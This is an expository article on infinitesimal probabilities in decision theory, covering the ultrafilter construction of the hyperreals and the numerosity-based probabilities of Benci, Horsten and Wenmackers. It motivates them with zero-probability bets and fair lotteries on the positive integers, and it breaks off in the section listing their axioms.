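# Infinitesimal probabilities built from ultrafilters, and which preferences they can represent

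## What problem are infinitesimal probabilities meant to solve?

An infinitesimal probability is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. No real number fits that description, so such probabilities require a larger number system. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s how to build one rigorously. The usual construction relies on an ultrafilter, a device from logic and set theory that sorts the subsets of an infinite set into large and small ones. In 1980 the philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis suggested that degrees of belief could take infinitesimal values, and Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, reports that philosophers in the area generally accepted the suggestion. Game theorists had a different reason to use infinitesimal probabilities, which Hammond (1997) explains in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*.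 They need to ask what would follow if a player departed from a best response, but their theory gives that departure probability zero.

Both groups wanted to repair expected utility theory, the standard account of how preferences among uncertain options fit together.

### States, acts and expected utility

A state is a full description of how the world might be, an outcome is what the agent gets, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, taking an umbrella is an act that leaves the agent dry if it rains and needlessly carrying an umbrella if it doesn't. An event is a set of states. A gamble is an act whose outcomes are real numbers on a utility scale fixed in advance. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, use the gamble that yields 1 if a coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. A lottery is a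 list of outcomes with a known probability for each, like a bet on a roulette wheel. It is simpler than an act because it has no states.

With finitely many states s₁, …, sₙ, a probability P and a utility function u, the expected utility of an act f is

EU(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)).

The coin gamble has expected utility 0 for an agent who thinks the coin is fair, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for an agent who gives heads a probability of 0.6. Expected utility represents an agent's preferences if EU(f) is at least as great as EU(g) exactly when the agent finds f at least as good as g. The agent does not need to calculate anything. The classical theorems start from the preferences and show that suitable numbers exist.

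### What the classical theorems assume

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem is about lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. It assumes that preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). It also assumes independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. The fourth assumption is the Archimedean axiom, also called continuity. Preferences satisfy all four assumptions exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some real-valued utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit,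 like a temperature scale.

The Archimedean axiom requires that no difference in value be infinitely larger than another. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C, with real probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, must be better than B, and another such lottery must be worse than B. Let A be gaining a penny, B the status quo and C death. The axiom then requires the agent to risk death for a penny if the probability of death is small enough. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, imagines an agent who rejects this requirement but accepts the rest of the classical theory.

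Arithmetic shows why real numbers cannot represent such an agent. Give the penny utility 1, the status quo 0 and death −d. An agent who refuses the mixture at every real probability α of getting the penny must have α − (1 − α)d ≤ 0, so that d ≥ α/(1 − α). At α = 0.999 this makes d at least 999, and as α approaches 1 the bound passes every real number. In a number system with infinite elements, d can simply be infinite. The agent then refuses at all real odds but accepts if the chance of death is small enough, say 1/d². (The usual defence of the axiom is that people do run tiny risks of death for small conveniences, whatever they say about pennies.)

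In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, the probabilities are part of the description of the options, so all agents must agree on them. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann relaxed this in 1963 by letting an act assign a lottery to each of finitely many states, as if the result of a horse race decided which roulette wheel to spin. To the four earlier assumptions they added state-independence: the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state that can affect their preferences. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) state that such an agent maximises expected utility for some utility function, unique as before, and some probability over states. The probability is also unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts. We can therefore infer the agent's beliefs, as well as their tastes, from their preferences.

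Leonard Savage had already proved a more ambitious result in 1954, without roulette wheels. His acts assign plain outcomes to states. He used seven postulates, as Molnar lists them. One requires a complete and transitive order, and another requires the choice between two acts to depend only on the states where they differ. The ranking of outcomes must stay the same given any event that is not null, where a null event is one on which a change of outcome never changes the agent's preference. The agent's preference between betting on two events must not depend on the prize. Some outcome must be better than some other, and an act that is better than every outcome of a second act must be at least as good as the second act. The remaining postulate, the sixth, lets the agent divide the states into finitely many events too small to reverse a given preference, and it plays the role of the Archimedean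 axiom. From these postulates Savage derived a unique probability defined on every set of states, together with a bounded utility function.

Bruno de Finetti's related theory deals with gambles rather than lotteries. It requires every gamble to have a price, a real number p such that the agent is indifferent between the gamble and p for certain. This requirement builds in the Archimedean restriction. Pedersen and Alexander start from de Finetti's theory but drop the requirement.

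### A bet that can only lose

Molnar describes a bet in which a friend rolls a fair die and you pay $1000 if it comes to rest on an edge. Otherwise nothing happens. You cannot gain by accepting, and you might lose $1000. Yet if landing on an edge has probability zero, the expected utility of accepting is 0·u(−$1000) + 1·u($0), which equals the utility of declining, so expected utility theory ranks the two options equally.

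Declining weakly dominates accepting, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. (The coin gamble above weakly dominates a sure loss of 1, since it does better on heads and the same on tails.) *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) begins with two complaints about expected utility theory: it permits the choice of weakly dominated acts, and it leaves conditional probabilities undefined on null events.

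A real die has a small positive chance of stopping on its edge, but the problem also arises without dice. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and you lose $1000 if every toss lands heads. The probability that you lose is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so zero is the only real probability it can have. Every infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero for the same reason, although one of them must occur. Wenmackers (2024), in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, gives this as a case where every possible future has probability zero beforehand.

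Regularity requires every possible event to have positive probability, which here includes the sequence of all heads. Real-valued probabilities on these sequences cannot satisfy regularity, even if the coin is biased. At most n sequences can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so only countably many can have a positive real probability, but there are uncountably many sequences. If the losing event instead has an infinitesimal probability ε, the bet is worth −1000ε (with utility measured in dollars), which is less than zero, so the agent declines.

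Declining for that reason means giving up the Archimedean axiom. An agent who uses the probability ε prefers not betting to the losing bet, and the losing bet to a sure loss of $1. A mixture that gives not betting the weight α and the sure loss the weight 1 − α is equivalent to a sure loss of 1 − α dollars. For every real α below 1, this is worse than the losing bet's expected value of −1000ε, so no such mixture is preferred to the losing bet, although the axiom requires that one be. All the utilities here are finite, so the violation comes from the infinitesimal probability, whereas in the penny example it came from the utility of death.

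Easwaran thinks the solution need not be numerical. A probability model contains a set of possibilities as well as a function that assigns probabilities, and the set already distinguishes impossible events from possible events with probability zero. An agent could therefore turn down the bet because it is dominated and leave the probability at zero. But using dominance only to break ties in expected utility can make preferences intransitive. Let E and F be disjoint possible events of probability zero. Losing $1000 on E and losing $1 on F have equal expected utility, and neither dominates the other, so the agent is indifferent between them. The agent is likewise indifferent between losing $1 on F and losing $999 on E. Transitivity then requires indifference between losing $1000 and losing $999 on E, but losing $999 dominates losing $1000, so the agent must strictly prefer it. The agent can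 avoid this contradiction by treating some of these bets as incomparable, but then its preferences are incomplete. To keep both completeness and transitivity, the agent needs a finer measure of how unlikely E and F are.

Easwaran's reply is stronger against a related argument for regularity, which concerns learning. The textbook definition of the probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), which is undefined when P(B) = 0. An agent could then not update on evidence that had probability zero beforehand. Easwaran points out that one can instead follow Karl Popper and take conditional probability as basic, with values even where P(B) = 0. Hammond sees a problem with this for game theory. Suppose a first chance move leads to c with probability 0 and otherwise to a second chance move, which leads to b with probability 0 and otherwise to a. The conditional probabilities at the two moves don't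 determine how likely b is relative to c, since the probability of b given that b or c occurs could be any number from 0 to 1. If c instead has infinitesimal probability δ at the first move and b has infinitesimal probability ε at the second, then b has probability (1 − δ)ε overall and c has probability δ, so their relative likelihood is determined.

### A fair lottery over the positive integers

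The other difficulty arises with a fair lottery that has one ticket for each positive integer. Whether a real-valued probability can describe it depends on which addition rule we accept. Finite additivity says that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, so a fair die shows 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 + 1/6. Countable additivity extends the rule to any infinite sequence of disjoint events. For example, if a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, the first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of ever getting heads is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms, the basis of modern probability theory, include countable additivity.

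Let every ticket in the lottery have the same real probability p.

1. If p > 0, there is a whole number n with n·p > 1, so n tickets together have a probability above 1.
2. If p = 0, countable additivity gives the whole lottery probability 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.
3. But some ticket is certain to win, so the whole lottery has probability 1, and neither value of p will do.

What makes the trouble is fairness. Giving ticket n the probability 1/2ⁿ satisfies regularity and countable additivity together, but it favours the early tickets.

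De Finetti avoided the contradiction by requiring only finite additivity, so that every ticket has probability zero while the whole lottery has probability one. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, object that this brings back the first difficulty. A free ticket has expected utility zero however large the prize, so the agent should be indifferent to having it. In a fair lottery over all the real numbers, the agent should be indifferent even to owning every rational-numbered ticket. If the agent learns that the winner is 1, 2 or 3, the probability that ticket 1 has won should surely be 1/3, but the textbook formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

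If p is infinitesimal, the first step of the argument fails, because n·p stays below 1 for every ordinary whole number n. The second step does not apply because p is not zero, so the free ticket is worth something and the conditional probability is p/3p = 1/3. However, the infinitely many p's do not in general add up to 1 in the ordinary sense.

### The separate questions

These successes suggest the broad claim that expected utility with infinitesimal probabilities can represent all preferences once we drop the Archimedean axiom. This claim combines five separate questions, and answering yes to one settles little about the next.

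The most basic question is whether the preferences have any order-preserving linear value, that is, a value that ranks options as the agent does and respects their sums and mixtures. No number system supplies one for preferences that violate transitivity or independence, so "all preferences" can mean at most those that satisfy the classical axioms other than the Archimedean one. Pedersen and Alexander prove that complete preferences over a suitably rich set of gambles have such a value, in some ordered field containing the real numbers, if they are coherent. Coherence here means roughly that no finite combination of the exchanges the agent would accept adds up to a weakly dominated result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that many deny that reason requires completeness, and that most decision theorists ask only that preferences be extendible to complete ones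 without breaking the other rules.

A linear value may still fail to split into probability times utility. The payoffs of gambles are already given as utilities, but the outcomes of most acts are not. Without state-independence, Anscombe and Aumann's other axioms guarantee only a separate utility function for each state. For example, an agent who gives rain a probability of 1/2 then has the same preferences as one who gives it 1/4 but whose utilities are twice as large if it rains and two-thirds as large if it stays dry. This problem already arises with real numbers, and infinitesimals do not solve it.

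Von Neumann and Morgenstern apply independence and the Archimedean axiom to lotteries with known probabilities. Savage's acts have no known probabilities to mix with, and his sixth postulate allows him to construct them. Theorems about mixtures therefore don't establish whether his other postulates, without the sixth, suffice for an expected utility with infinitesimals.

Infinitesimal probabilities are not countably additive, but neither is the probability in Savage's theorem, which is only finitely additive. Still, anyone who turned to infinitesimals because of the integer lottery will want to know in what sense, if any, the probabilities of its infinitely many tickets add up to one.

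Finally, the probabilities should be unique, since otherwise it is hard to call them the agent's beliefs. Benci and colleagues grant that uncountably many of their infinitesimal-valued functions may describe the same situation equally well, because each depends on the choice of an ultrafilter. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, discusses an objection he finds in Alan Hájek and Easwaran, that any choice of infinitesimals is arbitrary because no one can single out one particular extension of the real numbers. Hammond obtains unique infinitesimal probabilities, but only for finitely many states, in a field chosen beforehand, and with roulette lotteries whose probabilities may already be infinitesimal.

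## How does an ultrafilter produce infinitesimal numbers?

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … eventually falls below every positive real number but never reaches zero. If a whole sequence could count as a single number, this one would be a natural candidate for an infinitesimal. But we would need a rule for when two sequences are the same number and which of two is larger, even for sequences like 1, 0, 1, 0, … that don't converge. An ultrafilter supplies this rule by classifying sets of positions in a sequence as large or small.

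### Large and small sets of positions

A filter on the positive integers is a collection of sets of positive integers, called "large" sets, that obeys a few rules. The set of all positive integers is large and the empty set is not. If two sets are large, so is their intersection (the intersection rule). Any set that contains a large set is large (the superset rule). For example, the cofinite sets, which leave out only finitely many integers, form a filter.

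An ultrafilter is a filter that also satisfies the complement rule: for every set of positive integers, either the set or its complement is large. They can't both be large, because their intersection is empty. The cofinite sets don't form an ultrafilter, since neither the even numbers nor the odd numbers are cofinite. The sets that contain 7 do form one, but it produces no infinitesimals because {7} is large. A free ultrafilter has no finite large sets, so by the complement rule all cofinite sets are large. Either the evens or the odds must also be large, and the definition allows either choice.

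It follows that if we split the positive integers into finitely many disjoint pieces, exactly one piece is large. Much of the later argument relies on this fact. If no piece were large, the complement of every piece would be large, and so would the intersection of those complements. But that intersection is empty, and the empty set is not large. Two pieces can't both be large either, because their intersection is also empty.

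*Approaches to analysis with infinitesimals following Robinson, Nelson, and others* (Fletcher, Hrbacek and colleagues, 2017) describes a free ultrafilter as a finitely additive measure that takes only the values 0 and 1 and gives 1 to every cofinite set. Each integer then has measure 0 while the set of all integers has measure 1, as in de Finetti's treatment of the integer lottery.

No one has an explicit example of a free ultrafilter, and the proof that they exist uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. *Filters and Ultrafilters in Real Analysis* (2012) gives the usual argument, which considers all the free filters that include the cofinite sets. The union of any chain of ever larger free filters is again a free filter, so Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, yields a free filter that no larger one contains. This maximal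 filter obeys the complement rule. If neither A nor its complement were large, every large set would overlap A, since a large set that missed A would lie inside the complement and make it large. Adding A to the large sets, along with its overlaps with them and every set containing one of those overlaps, would then produce a bigger filter, contradicting maximality.

This construction requires some form of choice, as *Two ways of obtaining infinitesimals by refining Cantor's completion of the reals* (2011) notes. Easwaran counts this against hyperreal degrees of belief, because the standard axioms of set theory without choice are consistent with there being no hyperreals. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) replies that those axioms don't prove the countable additivity of Lebesgue measure (the standard theory of length) either, and nobody gives that up. The parallel is imperfect,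 because countable additivity needs only a weaker principle, which allows a sequence of choices but does not yield a free ultrafilter. In *Infinitesimal analysis without the Axiom of Choice* (2020), Hrbacek and Katz add axioms for infinitesimals to set theory without choice, and prove that the additions yield no new theorems about ordinary sets. The resulting theory is enough for calculus, but it doesn't produce a hyperreal field as a set, which would imply that free ultrafilters exist.

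### Turning sequences into numbers

Fix a free ultrafilter. The construction, called the ultrapower, then goes as follows.

1. Take all infinite sequences of real numbers.
2. Identify two sequences if the positions at which they agree form a large set. Write [r₁, r₂, r₃, …] for the class of all sequences identified with r₁, r₂, r₃, …. These classes are the hyperreal numbers.
3. Add and multiply position by position, so that [r₁, r₂, …] + [s₁, s₂, …] = [r₁ + s₁, r₂ + s₂, …], and likewise for products.
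4. Let [r₁, r₂, …] be less than [s₁, s₂, …] if the positions n with rₙ < sₙ form a large set.
5. Treat each real number r as the class of the constant sequence, [r, r, r, …].

The intersection and superset rules make the identification consistent. If r agrees with s on a large set and s agrees with t on a large set, then r agrees with t at least on the intersection of those sets, so r and t are also identified. By the same reasoning, sums, products and order do not depend on which sequence we pick from a class.

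Wenmackers (2012), in *Hyperreals and Their Applications*, compares this with the construction of the real numbers from sequences of rationals. In that construction, two sequences count as the same number if their difference tends to zero, so 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is another name for 0. The hyperreal construction treats 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 0, 0, 0, … as different numbers, since they agree at no position. But it can't treat all sequences as different numbers. As Wenmackers points out, multiplying 0, 1, 1, 1, … by 1, 0, 0, 0, … gives 0, 0, 0, …, whereas in a field the product of two nonzero numbers is never zero. Identifying sequences that agree on a cofinite set (all but finitely many positions) solves the problem for this pair, because the second sequence becomes 0. It fails for 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which also multiply to zero, because neither becomes 0. The first construction in this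 style, by Curt Schmieden and Detlef Laugwitz in 1958, used the cofinite sets and therefore didn't need the axiom of choice, but it did not give a field.

The complement rule solves this problem. *Nonstandard Methods in Ramsey Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (Di Nasso, Goldbring and Lupini, 2017) proves the two most important properties.

The order is total. Any two sequences r and s split the positions into those where rₙ < sₙ, those where rₙ = sₙ and those where rₙ > sₙ. Exactly one of these sets is large, by the fact about finite splittings, so exactly one of [r] < [s], [r] = [s] and [r] > [s] holds.

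Every nonzero hyperreal has an inverse. If [r] is not 0, the positions where rₙ = 0 do not form a large set, so by the complement rule the positions where rₙ ≠ 0 do. Let tₙ = 1/rₙ at those positions and tₙ = 0 elsewhere. Then rₙtₙ = 1 on a large set, so [r]·[t] = 1.

The other laws of an ordered field hold at every position, or on an intersection of large sets, and so they carry over directly.

### Infinitesimal, infinite and undecided numbers

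Let ε = [1, 1/2, 1/3, …]. It is positive because all its terms are. For any positive real r, the inequality 1/n < r holds for all but finitely many n. Every cofinite set is large because the ultrafilter is free, so ε < r, and ε is therefore a positive infinitesimal. If the ultrafilter were not free, and the large sets were, for example, those containing 7, then ε would equal 1/7, and every hyperreal would equal the real number in its seventh place.

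The inverse of ε is ω = [1, 2, 3, …], which exceeds every real number. Infinitesimals and infinite numbers come in many sizes. The number ε² = [1, 1/4, 1/9, …] is infinitely smaller than ε, since the ratio ε²/ε = ε is infinitesimal. The number 2^(−ω) = [1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …] is smaller than εᵏ for every positive integer k, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows nᵏ.

In the penny example, death can now have the utility −ω. If the chance of death is ε², the gamble is worth 1 − ε² − ε²ω = 1 − ε² − ε, which is positive, so the agent accepts.

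The value of some sequences depends on the ultrafilter. The class of 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 if the odd numbers form a large set and 0 if the even numbers do. It never equals 1/2, the long-run average of the terms. The ultrafilter can also determine whether a value is positive or negative. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreals to evaluate divergent sums, and defines the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … as the class of its partial sums, [1, −1, 2, −2, …]. This is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd numbers are large and −ω/2 if the even numbers are. The class [1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …] is a nonzero infinitesimal under every free ultrafilter, but it is positive under some and negative under others.

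The inequality [r] < [s] holds under every free ultrafilter exactly when rₙ < sₙ at all but finitely many positions. If rₙ < sₙ fails at infinitely many positions, some free ultrafilter makes that set of positions large, and [r] < [s] is false under that ultrafilter.

One free ultrafilter on the positive integers can give the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … the value 0 while another gives it the value 1, even if the continuum hypothesis holds (no set is larger than the integers but smaller than the reals). *Evaluating the Infinite* mentions that under this hypothesis, all such ultrafilters give the same hyperreals up to isomorphism. Di Nasso and colleagues explain that this means the resulting ordered fields have the same structure. But an isomorphism sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so it can't make the two ultrafilters agree about the sequence.

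### Rounding to the nearest real number

Call a hyperreal finite if it lies between two real numbers. Every finite hyperreal x is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part st(x). To find it, let r be the least upper bound of the real numbers below x. If x exceeded r by at least some positive real number d, then r + d/2 would be a real number below x, but r is an upper bound for those numbers. If x fell short of r by at least d, then r − d/2 would be a smaller upper bound, but r is the least one. So x and r differ by at most an infinitesimal. No other real number is infinitely close to x, because two different real numbers never differ by an infinitesimal.

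If a sequence has an ordinary limit, that limit is the standard part of its class. For example, the class of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … is 1 − 10^(−ω), which is less than 1 but has standard part 1. Taking standard parts of finite hyperreals preserves sums and products, but it preserves order only weakly. If x < y, then st(x) ≤ st(y), and the two standard parts may be equal. Losing $1000 with probability ε has expected utility −1000ε, whose standard part is 0, so taking the standard part restores the indifference that the infinitesimal was meant to remove.

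### What carries over from the real numbers

Functions and sets extend to the hyperreals the same way addition does. A function f takes [r₁, r₂, …] to [f(r₁), f(r₂), …]. A set A of real numbers has an extension *A, which contains [r₁, r₂, …] if the positions n where rₙ is in A form a large set. The extension of the positive integers is the set of hypernaturals, which contains the ordinary positive integers and infinite numbers such as ω, ω − 1 and ω².

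The transfer principle is that a first-order statement about real numbers, sets of reals and functions is true exactly when the corresponding statement about their extensions is true. A first-order statement can be about all numbers or some number, but not about all sets of numbers. For example, sin²x + cos²x = 1 holds even when x is infinite, and every positive hyperreal has a square root because every positive real does.

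Fletcher and colleagues credit this result in essence to the logician Jerzy Łoś. Its proof shows that a first-order statement about hyperreals is true exactly when the matching statement about their nth terms is true for a large set of n. For equations and inequalities, this holds by definition. "And" corresponds to an intersection of sets of positions and "not" to a complement, so the filter rules and the complement rule cover both. For a statement that some suitable number exists, choosing a suitable real number at each position where there is one gives a sequence whose class is the required hyperreal.

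The existence of infinitesimals is consistent with transfer. Every real number has a larger positive integer, and transfer turns this into the statement that every hyperreal has a larger hypernatural. This is true because the hypernatural may be infinite. The hyperreals do not satisfy the ordinary Archimedean property, which requires the larger number to be an ordinary positive integer.

Transfer also shows that every infinite hypernatural H determines a free ultrafilter, which consists of the sets A of positive integers for which H belongs to *A. *Tools, objects, and chimeras* (2012) notes that such an ultrafilter cannot be defined, even though Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah constructed a definable hyperreal field in 2004. Both can be true because a definition of the whole field need not single out any infinite number in it. *A Semi-Constructive Approach to the Hyperreal Line* (2022)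 argues that having a definition does not make the field the uniquely right one.

### Internal sets, and counting past infinity

The real numbers are complete, which means that every nonempty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound. This is a statement about all sets, and it fails for the hyperreals. The set of infinitesimals has 1 as an upper bound but has no least upper bound. If it had one, b, then b would be positive. If b were infinitesimal, 2b would be a larger infinitesimal, and if b were not infinitesimal, b/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

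Completeness does hold for internal sets, meaning that every nonempty internal set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. An internal set comes from a sequence of sets of reals A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and contains [r₁, r₂, …] if the positions n with rₙ in Aₙ form a large set. All other sets of hyperreals are external. The set of infinitesimals is external because it has an upper bound but no least one. The set of ordinary positive integers is external too. If it were internal, its complement in the hypernaturals would also be internal. Every nonempty internal set of hypernaturals has a least member, so there would be a least infinite hypernatural N, which is impossible because N − 1 is also infinite.

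If all the sets Aₙ are finite, the internal set is called hyperfinite. By transfer, hyperfinite sets share the first-order properties of finite ones. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … give the hyperfinite set {1, 2, …, ω}, which contains every hypernatural up to ω. It has a greatest member, and its internal number of elements is ω. We can sum over it by summing over each finite set and taking the class of the resulting sequence. The sum of ε over {1, 2, …, ω} is [1·1, 2·(1/2), 3·(1/3), …] = 1, so ω tickets, each with probability ε, have total probability exactly 1.

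However, there are far more of those tickets than positive integers. Di Nasso and colleagues prove that for any infinite hypernatural N, the set {1, 2, …, N} has at least as many members as there are real numbers. For each real r strictly between 0 and 1, let k(r) be the least hypernatural with k(r)/N > r. The hypernaturals with this property form an internal set, which contains N because N/N = 1, so k(r) exists and is at most N. Since k(r) is the least, k(r)/N exceeds r by at most 1/N, which is infinitesimal. The standard part of k(r)/N is therefore r, so different real numbers r give different members k(r) of the set.

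For example, when N = ω, the nth term of k(1/2) is the first whole number greater than n/2, so k(1/2) = [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …]. Similarly, k(1/3) = [1, 1, 2, 2, 2, …]. Dividing these by ω gives numbers infinitely close to 1/2 and 1/3.

So every internal set is either finite or uncountable. A lottery on {1, 2, …, ω} therefore has uncountably many tickets, while the lottery on the positive integers has only countably many. No hyperfinite set consists of exactly the ordinary positive integers.

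### Filling gaps by repeating the construction

For every sequence of hyperreals x₁, x₂, x₃, …, there is a hyperreal y greater than all of them. Let the nth term of y be 1 more than the largest of the nth terms of x₁, …, xₙ. For each k, the nth term of y exceeds the nth term of xₖ whenever n ≥ k, which is a cofinite set of positions, so y > xₖ.

The hyperreals still have gaps. One is between the finite hyperreals and the positive infinite ones, since there is no largest finite number and no smallest positive infinite one. To put a number in this gap, we need a larger field. We can build one by repeating the construction with the hyperreals in place of the real numbers and a larger set of positions.

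An ultrafilter on any infinite set obeys the same rules as before, and the elements of that set are the positions. The axiom of choice guarantees an ultrafilter that makes every set in a chosen family large, provided that any finitely many of those sets have an element in common. For example, suppose the positions are the finite subsets of some infinite set S. For each element of S, we require the collection of finite subsets containing it to be large. Any finitely many elements of S form a finite subset, which belongs to all of the corresponding collections, so an ultrafilter meeting this requirement exists. It is called a fine ultrafilter, and it can be used to build probabilities on S.

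To get a number larger than every element of an ordered field F, we use the elements of F as positions and choose an ultrafilter that counts the set of all z > z₀ as large for each z₀ in F. F has no greatest element, so any finitely many of these sets have an element in common, which guarantees that such an ultrafilter exists. We write Ω for the class of the function that has value z at position z. This function exceeds z₀ on a large set, so Ω > z₀ for every z₀ in F. The inverse 1/Ω is therefore smaller than every positive element of F, including any infinitesimals in F.

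Next, suppose that F splits into two nonempty parts, L and U, with every element of L below every element of U. If L has a greatest element b, then b + 1/Ω lies between the parts, because the distance from b to any element of U is a positive element of F and so exceeds 1/Ω. Similarly, if U has a least element c, then c − 1/Ω lies between them. If neither exists, we use the elements of U as positions and choose an ultrafilter that makes the set of all z < z₀ in U large for each z₀ in U. This is possible because U has no least element, so any finitely many of these sets have an element in common. The class of the function with value z at position z is above everything in L, since all its values are, and below each z₀ in U, since its values are below z₀ on a large set.

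Applying this to the gap between the finite and infinite hyperreals gives an infinite number λ that is smaller than every positive infinite number in the old field, including ω and √ω. Its inverse 1/λ is an infinitesimal larger than every infinitesimal in the old field.

The old numbers keep their order and arithmetic at each step, so we can repeat the process as often as we like, even through infinitely many stages. After each endless run of steps, we take the union of all the fields so far. Any two numbers in the union already lie together in one of the earlier fields, which determines their sum, product and order. We can then assign values to an agent's options one at a time, enlarging the field whenever it lacks a value the next option needs. Wenmackers notes that special "good" ultrafilters on larger sets can also fill many gaps at once, achieving any desired level of richness in a single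 step.

### Fields that need no ultrafilter

Some ordered fields with infinitesimals are much simpler. Fletcher and colleagues' simplest example is the field of rational functions, which are quotients of polynomials with real coefficients. Let the variable be ε, and count a function as positive if it is positive for all sufficiently small positive ε. Then ε itself is positive but smaller than every positive real number, and 1/ε is infinite. This field does not satisfy transfer, because ε has no square root in it. If p/q were a square root of ε, for polynomials p and q, then p² would equal εq². But the lowest power of ε in p² is even and the lowest in εq² is odd, so the two cannot be equal.

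The Levi-Civita field fixes this by allowing fractional powers and infinite series. Its elements are formal sums of terms aε^q, where each coefficient a is real and each exponent q is rational, with only finitely many exponents below any given bound. A series has the same sign as its nonzero coefficient with the smallest exponent. So 3ε − 1000ε² is positive, and √ε is infinitesimal but infinitely larger than ε. Inverses may require infinitely many terms, as in 1/(1 − ε) = 1 + ε + ε² + ….

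Hahn fields are more general than the Levi-Civita field. As Pedersen and Alexander define them, the exponents may come from any ordered group, meaning any ordered system in which one can add and subtract. The exponents in a series must be well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty subset of them has a least member, so that a first coefficient always determines the sign. A series with exponents 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … can belong to a Hahn field but not to the Levi-Civita field, because infinitely many of its exponents lie below 1. For some choices of exponents, a Hahn field also contains infinitesimals smaller than every power of ε, as the hyperreals do with 2^(−ω), whereas the Levi-Civita field has none. Pedersen and Alexander take the values of gambles from Hahn fields.

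All these fields have explicit definitions, and a series shows its orders of magnitude directly. But the fields lack the full transfer principle. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) examines this lack in the Levi-Civita field. That field obeys the first-order laws of real addition, multiplication and order, but it has no general method for extending every set and function on the reals. It therefore has no general counterpart of the hyperfinite sum that gave ω tickets a total probability of 1.

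## How are probabilities defined with these numbers?

A fair die lands on an even number with probability 3/6, because three of its six faces are even. If there are infinitely many states, we can't divide one count by the other, but we can still calculate the fraction of each finite subset of states that belongs to the event. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2013), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, use an ultrafilter to combine all these fractions into one hyperreal number, which they take as the probability of the event.

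### Counting in every finite subset

Let S be an infinite set of states, and suppose for now that all states are equally likely. The construction has four steps.

1. Use the nonempty finite subsets of S as positions, in place of the positive integers. A family of real numbers then has one term for each finite subset D.
2. Choose a fine ultrafilter on these positions. For each state s, the finite subsets that contain s then form a large collection.
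3. Build the hyperreal field from these families as before.
4. For each event A, let P(A) be the class of the family whose term at D is |A ∩ D|/|D|, the fraction of the states in D that belong to A.

For example, if the states are the positive integers and A is the set of even numbers, the term at {1, 2, 5} is 1/3 and the term at {2, 4} is 1. Neither term affects P(A) by itself, because a collection containing only one finite subset is not large. That subset leaves out some state s, and the collection of finite subsets that contain s is large, so a collection with none of them in it cannot be.

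Every subset A of S has a probability, because the fraction |A ∩ D|/|D| exists for every A. Lebesgue measure, by contrast, is undefined for some subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. P(S) is 1 because all its terms are 1. Finite additivity holds because, at every D, the fractions for two disjoint events sum to the fraction for their union.

Every nonempty event has positive probability. If A contains the state s, the fraction is at least 1/|D| for every D that contains s. Those subsets form a large collection because the ultrafilter is fine, so P(A) > 0. Enlarging an event therefore always raises its probability, even if the event is infinite and we add only one state.

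Let N be the class of the family whose term at D is |D|. Benci and colleagues call N the numerosity of S. The numerosity of an event A is the class of the family whose term at D is |A ∩ D|, and P(A) is this numerosity divided by N, just as for the die. Each single state has probability 1/N. For any n states, the finite subsets containing all of them form a large collection, so N ≥ n for every whole number n, and 1/N is infinitesimal.

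The textbook formula for conditional probability now works for every nonempty event. In the integer lottery, the probability of an even number given that the winner is one of the first five tickets is

P({2, 4})/P({1, 2, 3, 4, 5}) = (2/N)/(5/N) = 2/5.

This answer is the same under every fine ultrafilter, because N cancels.

### The axioms

Benci and colleagues also characterise these probabilities by five axioms.

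1. Domain: every subset of S is an event, and P takes its values in an ordered field that contains the real numbers.
2. Positivity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
3. Normalisation: P(A) = 1 exactly when A = S.
4. Additivity: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are disjoint.
5. Limit axiom: P(A | D) is a real number for every event A and every nonempty finite D. There is also a rule J that turns every family of real numbers indexed by the finite subsets into an element of the field. J preserves sums and products, leaves constants unchanged, and turns the family of values P(A | D) into P(A).

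The first four axioms imply regularity. If P(A) = 0, then the complement of A has probability 1, so the complement is all of S and A is empty.

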